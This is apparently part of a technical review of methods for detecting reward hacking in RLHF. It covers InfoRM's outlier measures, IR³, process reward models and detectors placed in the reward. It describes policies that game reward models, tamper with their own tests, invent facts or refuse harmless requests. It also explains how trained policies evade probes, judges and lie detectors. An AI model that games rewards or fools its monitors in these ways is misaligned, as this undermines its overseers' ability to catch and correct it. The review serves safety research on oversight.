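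Miao and colleagues say the result filters out information irrelevant to human preference, and their main example is length. But the first term of the objective favours keeping anything that predicts the labels, including length if raters usually pick the longer answer. The objective favours dropping length only if other features, such as the amount of detail, carry most of the same information. That may have happened here, since policies trained against InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than policies trained against an ordinary reward model. A bias in the labels that no other feature explains would probably remain in the representation.

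When InfoRM was used as the reward model in a repeat of the gold-reward-model experiment with 1.4-billion-parameter proxies, the gold score kept rising, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The ordinary reward model led to overoptimisation. On requests for help, GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM policy to one trained against an ensemble in 43.1% of comparisons and preferred the ensemble's policy in 23.8%. An ensemble of InfoRM models did better still, winning 48.7% of comparisons with the ordinary ensemble and losing 15.6%.

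### The Cluster Separation Index

Miao and colleagues trained a policy against an ordinary reward model, then used InfoRM to encode its responses from before and after training. They had GPT-4 flag the responses that showed signs of reward hacking. Across 16 sets of prompts, the encodings of most flagged responses were far from those of the starting model's responses. InfoRM can therefore monitor a policy that trains against a different reward model, although both reward models learned from the same preference data in this test.

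The Cluster Separation Index (CSI) reduces such a comparison to one number per checkpoint:

1. Encode a batch of the policy's responses with InfoRM and group them using DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points in dense regions and does not need the number of clusters in advance. Average the points in each cluster Cᵢ to find its centre.
2. For each centre, find the nearest response from the starting model and measure the straight-line distance dᵢ to it.
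3. Multiply each distance by the number of responses in the cluster and add the results: CSI = Σ |Cᵢ| · dᵢ.

If 100 responses form one cluster whose centre is 0.2 from the nearest starting response, the CSI is 100 × 0.2 = 20. If ten of them later form a separate cluster at a distance of 6 and the other 90 do not move, the CSI rises to 90 × 0.2 + 10 × 6 = 78. Because the index is a sum, doubling the batch size would roughly double it, so checkpoints are comparable only at equal batch sizes.

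The CSI can be used to monitor a training run but not to judge single responses. Ten good answers of a new kind would raise it as much as ten exploits in the same place. It can also miss scattered exploits. DBSCAN in scikit-learn labels all isolated points −1, and the paper's pseudocode treats every label as a cluster. With this implementation, isolated exploits at (6, 0) and (−6, 0) would share a centre at (0, 0). That centre could lie in the middle of the ordinary responses, in which case the exploits would add almost nothing to the index.

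On one set of requests for help, the CSI of a policy trained against the ordinary reward model jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. It stayed much lower for a policy trained against InfoRM. Miao and colleagues propose ending training when a change in CSI is more than ten times the average of all earlier changes. If earlier changes averaged 3 points, a jump of 40 would stop the run. A policy whose CSI rose by 3 points at every check would never trigger the rule, however far it drifted, because each change would equal the average. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor reacts with some delay and requires extra responses to test prompts.

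### Distance relative to normal variation

Straight-line distance treats every direction alike, even if the starting model's responses vary widely in one direction and hardly at all in another. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, an extension of the 2024 work, use the Mahalanobis distance D instead:

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting model's responses in InfoRM's representation. Suppose the representation has two uncorrelated coordinates with mean zero and variances of 1 and 0.04. The point (1, 1) has D² = 1²/1 + 1²/0.04 = 26, while (1, 0.1) has D² = 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. If the starting model's responses are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and 5% of responses have a D² above 5.99. A detector with that cut-off flags (1, 1) and passes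 (1, 0.1). It also passes (2, 0), which has D² = 4, even though (2, 0) is further from the mean than (1, 1) in a straight line.

The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) applies this test to a whole batch. For each response from the trained policy, p is the probability that an ordinary response would have a distance at least as large. The MOP is the share of responses with p below a threshold such as 0.01. At that threshold, a MOP of 1% is normal, because about 1% of the starting model's own responses should fall below it. Since each response has its own p-value, the same calculation can also flag single responses, which the CSI cannot do.

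Real representations have many more coordinates, which makes the test less sensitive to a change in just one of them. With 128 coordinates, an ordinary response has an average D² of 128, and the 1% cut-off is about 168. Suppose an exploit looks ordinary in 127 coordinates and lies six standard deviations from the mean in the remaining one. Its D² would be about 127 + 36 = 163, so the detector would not flag it. With only two coordinates, the same deviation would put D² far above the cut-off.

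A small reference sample can also cause false alarms. The chi-squared distribution is exact only if μ and Σ are known, and a covariance estimated from few responses makes new responses look more distant than they are. For normally distributed data with 128 coordinates and 500 reference responses, ordinary new responses have an average D² of about 173, already above the 1% cut-off. With 10,000, the average is about 130. The MOP was low early in the paper's training runs, so such false alarms do not seem to have dominated there. A developer with a smaller reference sample would do better to set the cut-off from held-out responses of the starting model.

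Miao and colleagues also make two adjustments that weaken the link between the threshold and the false-alarm rate. They apply an extra mapping to the representations that preserves local structure and makes hacked responses stand out more. They then use a Mahalanobis filter that keeps only points inside a high-probability region, to make the data closer to normally distributed. If this filter removes unusual starting responses from the reference sample, it shrinks the estimated variance, which makes genuine but unusual answers easier to flag. For example, cutting off a single normal variable at two standard deviations reduces its variance by 23%.

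### Evidence from four language models

The 2025 tests used Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with prompts from 15 datasets. In every setting, responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked had much larger Mahalanobis distances than the trained policies' other responses, which stayed close to the starting distribution. On Llama2-7B, the two groups overlapped heavily in Euclidean distance, and cosine similarity hardly distinguished them. The plots from Miao and colleagues show the separation by Mahalanobis distance but do not give developers an AUC or a false-alarm rate.

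The MOP stayed low early in training against an ordinary reward model and then rose sharply. Miao and colleagues used this rise to decide when to stop training a policy based on Llama2-7B. GPT-4 judged the resulting policy better than one trained with a KL penalty on both datasets tested. This is the most direct evidence that the MOP is a useful warning signal during training, because GPT-4's judgments do not depend on InfoRM's representation.

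They also used the MOP to choose settings. It rose late in training when β was below 0.1 and stayed low when β was 0.1 or higher. The best win rate was also at 0.1. A developer without a gold reward model could use the same approach, but with some caution, because a policy that training left unchanged would also have a low MOP. The policy with the lowest MOP may therefore not be the best.

### Penalising distance during training

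The matching penalty, called information bottleneck latent (IBL) regularisation, subtracts the distance from the reward:

maximise E[r(x, y) − γ · D(s)].

A γ of 0.1 worked best in the tests. With that value, the penalty in the two-coordinate example is 0.51 for the point (1, 1) and 0.11 for (1, 0.1), so the first needs at least 0.40 more reward to match the second after the penalty. With 128 coordinates, the distance is about 11.3 for an ordinary response and about 13.0 for one at the 1% cut-off. The penalty differs by only about 0.17 between them, so it discourages large deviations without forbidding moderate ones.

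A KL penalty penalizes the policy for changing its word probabilities, even when the new wording means the same thing, while the distance penalty applies only to changes that affect InfoRM's representation. Miao and colleagues argue that this leaves the policy more room to improve, and their results on requests for help support this. On those requests, Llama3-8B trained using InfoRM with the distance penalty won 62.4% of comparisons against InfoRM with a KL penalty, lost 16.8% and tied the rest. The margin was smaller on prompts that test harmlessness, with 32.0% wins and 26.0% losses.

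The penalty mattered most on safety prompts, where InfoRM alone still allowed some reward hacking. The table compares both versions of InfoRM with an ordinary reward model plus a KL penalty, using safety prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders.

| Language model | InfoRM: wins (%) | InfoRM: losses (%) | With distance penalty: wins (%) | With distance penalty: losses (%) |
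|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 39.6 | 24.6 | 47.3 | 12.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 24.0 | 27.1 | 41.5 | 17.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.6 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 23.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5 | 35.5 | 35.5 | 20.6 |

Without the distance penalty, InfoRM lost more often than it won on two of the four models, so the bottleneck alone is not a reliable replacement for the KL penalty. The distance penalty made little difference to helpfulness in a separate test that reduced the risk of hacking by using twice as many helpfulness prompts as harmlessness prompts. The policy trained with the penalty won 26.3% of comparisons against InfoRM alone and lost 24.0%.

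Miao and colleagues also derive the penalty from a worst-case argument. The argument assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates s, and that the true weights lie somewhere in a region around the estimated ones. The lowest reward consistent with that region is the estimated reward minus a multiple of √(sᵀΣ⁻¹s). Measuring s from the average starting response turns this term into the distance penalty. InfoRM computes the reward with a small neural network instead of a linear function, so the equivalence the paper claims is only approximate for the actual system.

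The term has nearly the same form as the uncertainty in the Laplace approximation, so it too stays small in directions where the reference data vary a lot. For example, if the starting model writes both very short and very long answers, a policy can write long answers without increasing the term much.

A low MOP after training with this penalty is weak evidence of less hacking, because the penalty directly reduces the distances used to compute the MOP. The win rates are better evidence, although they come from the same evaluator that labelled the exploits.

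### Outliers that are not exploits

GPT-4 labelled a response as hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), by several of the same researchers, uses the same labelling protocol but connects reward hacking to a different signal, called energy loss. All three faults are easy to see in the text. The criteria do not include flattery or confident falsehoods, so the tests do not show whether such exploits would also be outliers.

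GPT-4 also received only the prompt and the response, not the proxy reward, so a repetitive answer with a low reward would count as hacked although it exploits nothing. This error may be small late in training, when most responses earn high rewards, but a stricter test would count only bad answers with high proxy rewards as hacked.

Distance from the starting model measures novelty, and training is supposed to produce some novelty. If the starting model answers difficult questions in a single sentence and the trained policy learns to explain its reasoning correctly, the policy's answers may fall outside the starting distribution because they are better. The good responses in the paper's runs stayed close to the starting ones, which is encouraging. But all four starting models had already learned from ChatGPT conversations, so they may not have had to change much to give good answers.

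A high reward can also make a response an outlier by itself, because InfoRM computes the reward from the same coordinates that determine the distance. If the reward is a weighted sum of those coordinates, a response whose reward is z standard deviations above the starting average must have a D² of at least z². In the two-coordinate example, the detector would flag any response three standard deviations above average, since its D² would be at least 9 and the threshold is 5.99. With 128 coordinates, a response with otherwise typical values would have to be about 6.4 standard deviations above average to be flagged. In both cases, the detector would flag the response whether or not it deserved the reward. Comparing exploits and good answers with equal proxy rewards would show how much the distance adds beyond the reward itself.

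### Exploits that are not outliers

A policy can also overuse something that the starting model already does occasionally, as in the list habit that Eisenstein and colleagues found. If the starting model writes lists 8% of the time, a 1% cut-off can't treat them all as outliers. The trained policy could then write six times as many lists without clearly raising the MOP. The CSI might not change much either, because the centre of a cluster of lists would lie near a list from the starting model. Comparing how often each kind of response occurs before and after training would reveal the change.

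Outliers did not reliably indicate hacking in ordinary reward models. Both InfoRM papers repeated the analysis on a reward model without the bottleneck, where the responses were more dispersed and many outliers were not hacked. Miao and colleagues therefore restrict the CSI, the MOP and the distance penalty to InfoRM, so a developer with an ordinary reward model would have to train a new one to use them. An ordinary reward model's activations can still contain signs of hacking, which ARA's Auditor detected with the help of labelled examples.

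They attribute the difference to the bottleneck's compact representation. In the 2024 tests, hacked responses appeared as outliers at all three representation sizes and all three values of β tried. The tests did not show whether the compression itself matters or only the small number of dimensions. A useful control would be an ordinary reward model with a 128-dimensional layer and no information penalty.

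### Reconstructing the reward that a policy follows

An outlier measure does not explain why a response scored well. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with ARA, tries to explain this. It infers a reward function from a trained policy's behaviour, then splits that function into features that people can inspect. The method needs responses from the policy before and after training, but not the original reward model.

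The reconstruction relies on the exact solution to the RLHF objective, under which a response that training made much more likely must have had a high reward. For each prompt, Beigi and colleagues take one response y⁺ from the trained policy and four from the starting one. They train a network R to pick out y⁺ by minimising

−log[e^(R(x, y⁺)) / Σ e^(R(x, yⱼ))],

where the sum runs over all five responses. If the five scores are equal, the loss is log 5, or 1.61. If y⁺ leads each of the others by 3, it falls to 0.18. R learns whatever distinguishes the two policies, which can include harmless side effects of training.

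Beigi and colleagues tested the reconstruction on Llama-2-7B policies trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although they claim at least 0.89 in every case in the paper's introduction. They then trained new policies on the reconstructed rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new policies' responses to the original policies' responses 46 to 49% of the time, so the two were hard to tell apart.

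To split R into features, they train a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each list of activations using a few features from a large dictionary. The final layer of R is linear, so the reward becomes a sum:

R̂ = Σ ωᵢ · fᵢ + constant,

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i in a response and ωᵢ is the reward per unit of that feature. Finding the features responsible for hacking requires roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of it. For each feature, the method takes the average contribution H̄ᵢ on these examples and compares it with the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of its contribution in general:

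Hᵢ = (H̄ᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ.

The method selects features with a positive H̄ᵢ and an Hᵢ above 2. Suppose restating the question normally contributes 0.1 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but 0.7 on hacked responses. Its index is 3, so the method selects it. Answering directly might normally contribute 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 1.6 on hacked responses. Its contribution is larger, but its index is only 0.2, so it stays in the clean part of the reward.

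The method selected 22 features for policies that had learned to write overly long answers. GPT-4o summarised the text that activated each feature, and the summaries fell into four groups: wordy elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. The method then used the total contribution of the selected features as a suspicion score. The table gives the AUCs of this score, the proxy reward and a simple rule designed for each kind of hacking.

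| Kind of hacking | Proxy reward | Simple rule | Selected features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overoptimisation against a gold reward model | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Overly long answers | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive refusals | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

These AUCs apply to known kinds of hacking, because IR³ selects features using examples of the same kind. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use against unanticipated hacking. InfoRM needs no such examples and could in principle flag a new exploit if the exploit is unusual. IR³ also works only after training, whereas a developer can compute the CSI or the MOP during a run.

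Beigi and colleagues compared how well IR³ and InfoRM reduce hacking. With IR³, penalising the selected features in further training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while InfoRM cut them to 14.5%. IR³ may have done better partly because it had labelled examples of excessive refusal, which InfoRM did not have.

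## How the detectors fare when optimisation gets stronger

Most of the detection results so far come from fixed sets of exploits and genuine answers. During training, however, the policy keeps changing in whatever direction raises its reward. A detector can face four tests, each more severe than the last:

- **Known exploits:** the test uses the same kind of exploit that the developer used to build or tune the detector.
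- **New exploits:** the test uses a kind that played no part in building the detector.
- **Longer optimisation:** the policy trains for more steps against the proxy reward, or best-of-n sampling uses a larger n. The detector watches but does not affect the reward.
- **Detector in the reward:** the detector's verdict changes the reward, so the policy gains by avoiding detection.

ARA's Auditor reached AUCs of 0.79 to 0.84 on known exploits and 0.55 to 0.77 on new kinds. ARA's rule for selecting training examples favours exploits whose activations depart from the direction that separates preferred from rejected responses, so the Auditor might have learned to measure only that direction. To test this, Beigi and colleagues built a harder set of known exploits, choosing exploits that follow the direction and genuine responses that depart from it. The Auditor's average AUC fell only from 0.82 to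 0.79, while a classifier based on the direction alone fell from 0.64 to 0.43, which is worse than guessing. The Auditor can therefore catch some exploits that its selection rule would not have chosen, at least within the three kinds of hacking in the study.

### Why a fixed test set does not settle the harder tests

A miss rate from a fixed test set is an average over the kinds of exploit in it:

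miss rate = Σ pₖ · mₖ,

where pₖ is the share of exploits of kind k and mₖ is the detector's miss rate on that kind. Suppose 95% of the test exploits are padded answers, of which the detector misses 5%, and the rest are confident falsehoods, of which it misses 90%. The overall miss rate is 9.25%. If training moves the policy from padding to confident falsehoods, the miss rate rises to 90% although the detector has not changed.

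Longer optimisation changes the shares because the policy moves towards the exploits with the highest proxy reward, which the detector may or may not miss. If the detector's verdict is part of the reward, the policy gains most from the kinds of exploit with a high mₖ. It may also learn to write a familiar exploit in a harder-to-detect form, which raises mₖ itself.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda trained Qwen3-4B to write short biographies, with a reward for detail, accuracy and quality that the policy could raise by inventing facts. Their detector, a probe on the policy's activations, caught 68% of the bad responses in its own training dataset but only about 30% of the exploits that emerged during policy training. The probe had been trained on other tasks, so part of the drop may come from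 the change of task rather than from optimisation.

### A rare miss in a large batch

Larger searches cause trouble even if the detector's miss rate stays the same. Suppose 1 response in 100 is an exploit and the detector misses 9% of exploits, close to the 8.6% that Beigi and colleagues report for sycophancy. A developer draws n responses, discards the flagged ones and keeps the remaining response with the highest proxy reward. Each draw has a probability of 0.01 × 0.09 = 0.0009 of being an unflagged exploit, so

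P(at least one unflagged exploit) = 1 − (1 − 0.0009)ⁿ.

This is 1.4% for batches of 16 and 59% for batches of 1,000. The rates are illustrative, and the formula assumes independent draws.

Best-of-n sampling tends to pick an unflagged exploit, even if it is the only one among 1,000 responses, because its proxy reward is high. A random pick would rarely select it. To keep the risk at 1.4% with 1,000 draws, the detector could miss only 0.14% of exploits. If the reward model's errors meet certain assumptions, the guarantees for limited searches bound the average loss of quality from such picks, but they don't bound how often the picks happen.

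Real exploits probably cluster on certain prompts. Suppose they all occur on a tenth of the prompts, where 1 response in 10 is an exploit. The overall rate is still 1 in 100, but now only about 10% of batches of 1,000 responses contain an unflagged exploit, including nearly every batch on the vulnerable prompts.

The detector's misses may also depend on the proxy reward. Among the exploits in the ARA tests, the rank correlation between the proxy reward and the reward after the Auditor gated it was between −0.04 and −0.25. Higher-scoring exploits therefore tended to lose slightly more of their reward, which would weaken the selection effect. However, the correlations are small and come from a fixed set of exploits.

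### Three levels of pressure on process reward models

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested process reward models, which grade each step of a solution, under three levels of pressure. These models should act as their own detectors, because they are meant to identify faulty reasoning.

At the first level, Tiwari and colleagues edited finished solutions. Rewording them without changing the mathematics moved the score by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases for both 7-billion-parameter process reward models tested, Skywork and Qwen. Edits that broke the logic lowered the scores inconsistently. At the second level, they used an automated search to look for text that would raise the scores of wrong solutions when added. At the third, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with the process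 reward model's score as its only reward.

The search easily fooled a smaller Skywork model with 1.5 billion parameters, raising its average score for wrong solutions to new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. During policy training, the model's scores rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the policy's accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4%, or about one of the year's 30 problems.

The search failed to raise Qwen's average score, which fell slightly for the new solutions. But policy training raised Qwen's score to a perfect 1.0 within 100 steps, while accuracy dropped to zero. The policy had learned to write a single introductory sentence with no mathematics in it. Qwen scores a solution by its worst step, and a response that attempts nothing contains no wrong step. The search could not have found this exploit because it only added text to existing solutions, so Qwen's good result against the search did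 not predict how it would fare under policy training.

Tiwari and colleagues also estimated how much of the gain in the smaller Skywork model's scores came from style. On new problems, the starting policy's solutions scored 0.246 and the trained policy's scored 0.641. Rewording the trained policy's solutions while keeping their mathematics lowered their score to 0.472, so style accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. Little of the rest reflected correct mathematics, given the policy's low accuracy on its training problems. The first-level tests had suggested that style barely mattered, but they used the larger Skywork model, so the difference in results may partly reflect model size.

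The problems were also very hard for such a small policy. It produced almost no correct solutions to reinforce, so it could learn little except how to raise its reward-model score. In a coding task, Wong and colleagues found that all unmonitored runs ended in reward hacking when the starting policy could solve 20% of the problems, compared with 60% of runs when it could solve 49%. The AIME result is therefore a severe case, and the divergence might be smaller on problems the policy can learn to solve.

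Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining process reward models with different weaknesses. Their evidence that Skywork and Qwen complement each other is mixed. They describe Skywork as better at noticing a solution that belongs to a different question, but in their table of averages, Qwen's score drops more for such solutions (0.32, against 0.20 for Skywork).

### Cautious training before online optimisation

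Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, tested whether cautious early training protects a policy from reward hacking later. They used direct preference optimisation to train three versions of Qwen3-14B offline, on a fixed set of preference pairs. A weight β controlled how close each version stayed to its starting point. They then trained each version online, on its own new answers to GSM8K school mathematics problems. The online reward was the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, each trained on its own bootstrap sample. They recorded the ensemble's disagreement but did not penalise it, and they measured real quality by checking the answers.

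To measure hacking, they divided the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values, then subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio. They added up this gap over the run, counting only the periods when it was positive.

| Offline weight β | Accumulated gap | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The most cautious version had the largest accumulated gap. Sahoo and colleagues say this is because cautious training narrows responses to a range where the reward models disagree, and online training then exploits the disagreement. The last step is plausible, since disagreement also grew in Coste and colleagues' runs with the mean rule.

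The earlier steps don't fit the paper's own measurements. Before online training, the three versions had almost the same entropy (a measure of how varied their word choices are), at 0.81 to 0.82. The most cautious version's entropy then rose slightly instead of collapsing, and its responses were closer to the reward models' training data than the other versions' were. The paper's main proposition is that entropy falls as β rises, but the proof in its appendix reaches the opposite conclusion. In the exact solution to the training objective, a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, so there is no reason to expect it to become narrower than it was.

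The measure of hacking is also unreliable. In the least cautious run, the gap fell to −3 million, probably because the formula divides by the starting value. To avoid dividing by zero, it adds a constant of about 0.00000012. If the first evaluation contained no correct answers, a later accuracy of 36% would count as 3 million times the starting value. The accumulated gap ignores negative values, so after its first correct answers such a run would show almost no hacking, whatever happened to the proxy reward. The low figure for the least cautious version may therefore be an artefact.

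Three settings of β are also too few to support the paper's claim of statistical significance. If β had no effect, the three gaps would fall in the predicted order one time in six, so a p-value below 0.05 is impossible. The online KL penalty also depended on β, so the result is hard to attribute to offline training. Sahoo and colleagues recommend a β of about 1.08, based on a three-parameter curve fitted to three points, which would match almost any rising set of results.

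The correlation between disagreement and hacking within each run matters most for detection, but the paper describes it only as "moderate", "higher" and "highest". Average disagreement was 16% higher in the most cautious version than in the least cautious, which is too small a difference to identify the worst run without knowing what level is normal.

### When the detector's verdict enters the reward

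A simple calculation shows how a detector can reduce hacking and lose its ability to detect what remains. Suppose 1% of the starting policy's responses are exploits and the reward model overrates each of them by 0.5. The detector misses 9% of them, and training subtracts 0.5 from the reward of every response it flags. For simplicity, ignore false alarms. The exact solution to the RLHF objective, in which β is the weight of the KL penalty, then gives these results:

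| Policy | Exploits among all responses (%) | Exploits that the detector misses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 9 |
| Trained without the detector's verdict, β = 0.1 | 60 | 9 |
| Trained with the verdict, β = 0.1 | 13 | 94 |
| Trained with the verdict, β = 0.05 | 95 | Over 99 |

At β = 0.1, the detector prevents most exploits. But training makes each unflagged exploit about 148 times (e^(0.5/0.1)) as likely relative to a genuine answer, while the relative likelihood of a flagged exploit doesn't rise. The detector therefore misses almost all the exploits that remain. Halving β squares this factor of 148, and the policy is soon almost as bad as it would be without a detector. A developer who watched only the number of flags would see few flags in both cases.

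Wong and colleagues studied this situation in a coding task with a loophole that let programs interfere with their own tests. They trained Qwen3-4B for 400 steps with each of ten random seeds. One detector was a probe that read the policy's activations, and the other was a language model judge, Qwen3 235B, that read the policy's output. Neither read the reward model's activations, and each penalised the responses it flagged. With either detector, most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the policies solved fewer problems than a policy trained without the loophole.

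Wong and colleagues simulated detectors with 90% and 70% accuracy by randomly flipping some of the true labels. These matched or outperformed real detectors of equal or higher accuracy, because random errors have no pattern for the policy to learn.

The task's rewards determine how much accuracy a detector can lose before hacking becomes the better choice. Passing the tests earns 3 points and code that compiles earns 0.5. With a penalty of 3, which reproduces the paper's figures, an exploit with a 90% chance of being caught earns 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt with a 35% chance of success and a 10% chance of a false alarm earns 1.05 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.25. Hacking earns more once the detector catches less than 75% of exploits. In three runs that Wong and colleagues examined closely, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%.

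The policy evaded the probe in two stages. It first wrote exploits that the probe had misjudged from the start. Later, its activations also changed, so the probe gave the same text a lower suspicion score than it would have from the starting policy's activations. A detector such as ARA's Auditor has an advantage because it reads the activations of a frozen reward model, and the policy cannot change how that model represents a given text. The policy can still search for texts that the Auditor misjudges.

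A judge's accuracy before policy training was a poor predictor of its accuracy during training. Four language models did about equally well as judges on a fixed set of responses, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy as the policy trained. The policy trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for the policy trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judges reason before answering helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

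A stronger penalty reduced hacking but also increased the policy's incentive to evade the probe. Under the heaviest penalty, which grew with the suspicion score, the policy ended up giving almost only wrong answers in 40% of runs. Dropping flagged responses from training instead of penalising them prevented the changes in activations, but the policy still learned exploits that the probe missed. Dropping responses flagged by judges brought no benefit.

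Wong and colleagues then lowered the detection thresholds and used easier problems. They also used a more capable judge or, when the detector was a probe, dropped responses. In a medical chat task, hacking fell by about 23 percentage points, to the level of a policy trained without the loophole. In the biography task, it fell by 86 points with the judge but only 9 with the probe. In the abstract in the paper's conference listing, they claimed a reduction from 70–100% to 0%. In the later version, they claim less and state that no method fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance.

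Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, report that policies trained with a lie detector sometimes become honest and sometimes learn to evade it. In one example they examined by hand, the detector responded mainly to whether a statement was true but relied partly on spurious cues, and they could write a text that fooled it. A policy under enough optimisation pressure might find such cues by trial and error. Wang and colleagues describe a similar risk for detectors that read a model's written reasoning, since training against them can teach the model to hide its intent.

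Research on reward-model detectors mostly reports the quality of the final policy, not whether the detector still works on it. For example, the policy trained with ARA's Auditor still gamed some code problems, but Beigi and colleagues don't report what share of those cases the Auditor would catch. The policy would look equally good in their results whether that share was 10% or 90%.

### The main detectors compared

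The table lists the most severe test for each detector. A policy trained on an ensemble's average score has not been trained against the disagreement among the ensemble's models, so results from such policies count as tests of longer optimisation.

| Detector | Strongest test | Frozen or updated | Policy trained against it? | Model size (parameters) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance penalty, five reward models (Coste and colleagues) | Detector in the reward | Frozen | Yes | Policy 1.4 billion, reward models 44 million | Less overoptimisation, and none with a small KL penalty added |
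| Pretrain ensemble, average score (Eisenstein and colleagues) | Longer optimisation | Frozen | No, only against the average | Reward models up to 3 billion | Less hacking, but five shared exploits remained |
| Three reward models, average score (*Pessimism's Paradox*) | Longer optimisation | Frozen | No, only against the average | Policy 14 billion, reward models 1.7 billion | Disagreement slightly higher after cautious training, hacking measure unreliable |
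| Adv-RM's retrained reward model | Repeated search, then policy training | Updated for two rounds, then frozen | Yes | Reward model 8 billion | Search stopped succeeding, policies improved for two to three times as many steps |
| ARA's Auditor | Detector in the reward | Updated against the Hacker, then frozen | Yes | Policies 7 to 8 billion | Less hacking in all three tasks, detection on the final policy unknown |
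| InfoRM's distance penalty | Detector in the reward | Frozen | Yes | Policies 7 to 8 billion | Fewer lost comparisons on safety prompts, detection on the final policy unknown |
| Probe on the policy's activations | Detector in the reward | Frozen | Yes | Policy 4 billion | Most coding runs still ended in hacking |
| Language model judge | Detector in the reward | Frozen | Yes | Policy 4 billion, judge 235 billion | Most coding runs still ended in hacking, judge's accuracy fell by 43% |

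This table doesn't compare the detectors fairly, so those based on reward models may only look better than the probe and the judge. Wong and colleagues chose tasks with a loophole that the policy reliably finds, and they counted how often it did. Coste and colleagues relied on a gold reward model and Miao and colleagues on GPT-4's comparisons, either of which may overlook exploits. ARA's code task is the closest to a like-for-like comparison because cheating was also measured directly there, although GPT-4 did the classifying.

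### Updating the detector or keeping one untouched

A frozen detector can't adapt when the policy exploits its weaknesses. Wang and colleagues therefore favour updating the evaluator alongside the policy, preferably adversarially, by training it on the policy's latest exploits. Adv-RM does this in a limited way, with two rounds of search and retraining. Updating during the run would also let ARA's Auditor learn from the policy it is meant to restrain, not only from the Hacker.

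Each update needs new responses labelled by something other than the detector. If the detector labels its own training data, it marks every exploit it misses as genuine, and the update reinforces the mistake. Wang and colleagues warn that an evaluator and a policy can adapt to each other until both settle on the same shortcut. They cite a system that generated its own reward signals and often failed to develop a reliable evaluator without human preference data. Updating also changes the reward during training, so a rise in reward may mean only that the detector has become more lenient.

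Once a detector is part of the reward, its flags no longer reliably measure how often the model misbehaves. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a model that misbehaves 5% of the time according to a monitor. Training against the monitor could make the misbehaviour undetectable to it instead of removing the misbehaviour. A developer can check which happened by using a second detector that was kept out of training.

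*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robot behaviour, also recommends measuring gains with a verifier that no search has optimised against, because a policy that has only learned to satisfy its training verifier will do badly with others. The survey also gives a statistical reason. Some failure detectors guarantee an error rate only if new cases resemble the calibration cases, so the guarantee holds for a frozen policy but weakens once a policy trains against the detector. The thresholds that ensembles and outlier measures take from reference responses have the same limitation.

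A detector kept out of training can still lose accuracy when a model is optimised against a different detector. Wong and colleagues took responses from three runs trained against Qwen3 235B and gave them to three other judges not used in training. Those judges' accuracy fell by 30 to 34%, compared with 43% for Qwen3 235B. The estimates are rough, with intervals as wide as 14 to 51%, but most of the loss of accuracy seems to have carried over to the held-out judges. All four judges were language models reading the same text with the same prompt. A held-out detector of a different type, such as an auditor of the reward model's activations, might share fewer weaknesses with a language-model judge, though no study has tested this pairing.

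A held-out detector also loses some of its independence each time a developer uses it to make a decision. Choosing the best of 20 checkpoints by the detector's output is best-of-n sampling with n = 20, which applies up to about 2 nats of selection. That is far less pressure than training, but it accumulates if the developer also uses the detector to choose thresholds, penalties and stopping times.

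The most practical arrangement is to update the detector used in training, keep a different one untouched, and have people check a small random sample of unflagged responses. The sample can be small because it only has to reveal a large failure. In the earlier calculation with β = 0.1, about 12% of the trained policy's unflagged responses were exploits, so a random sample of 30 would have a 98% chance of containing at least one. If a random sample of 300 contains none, a developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Both figures assume that reviewers recognise an exploit when they read one, which is least likely for exploits that appeal to the same human biases that affected the original preference labels.
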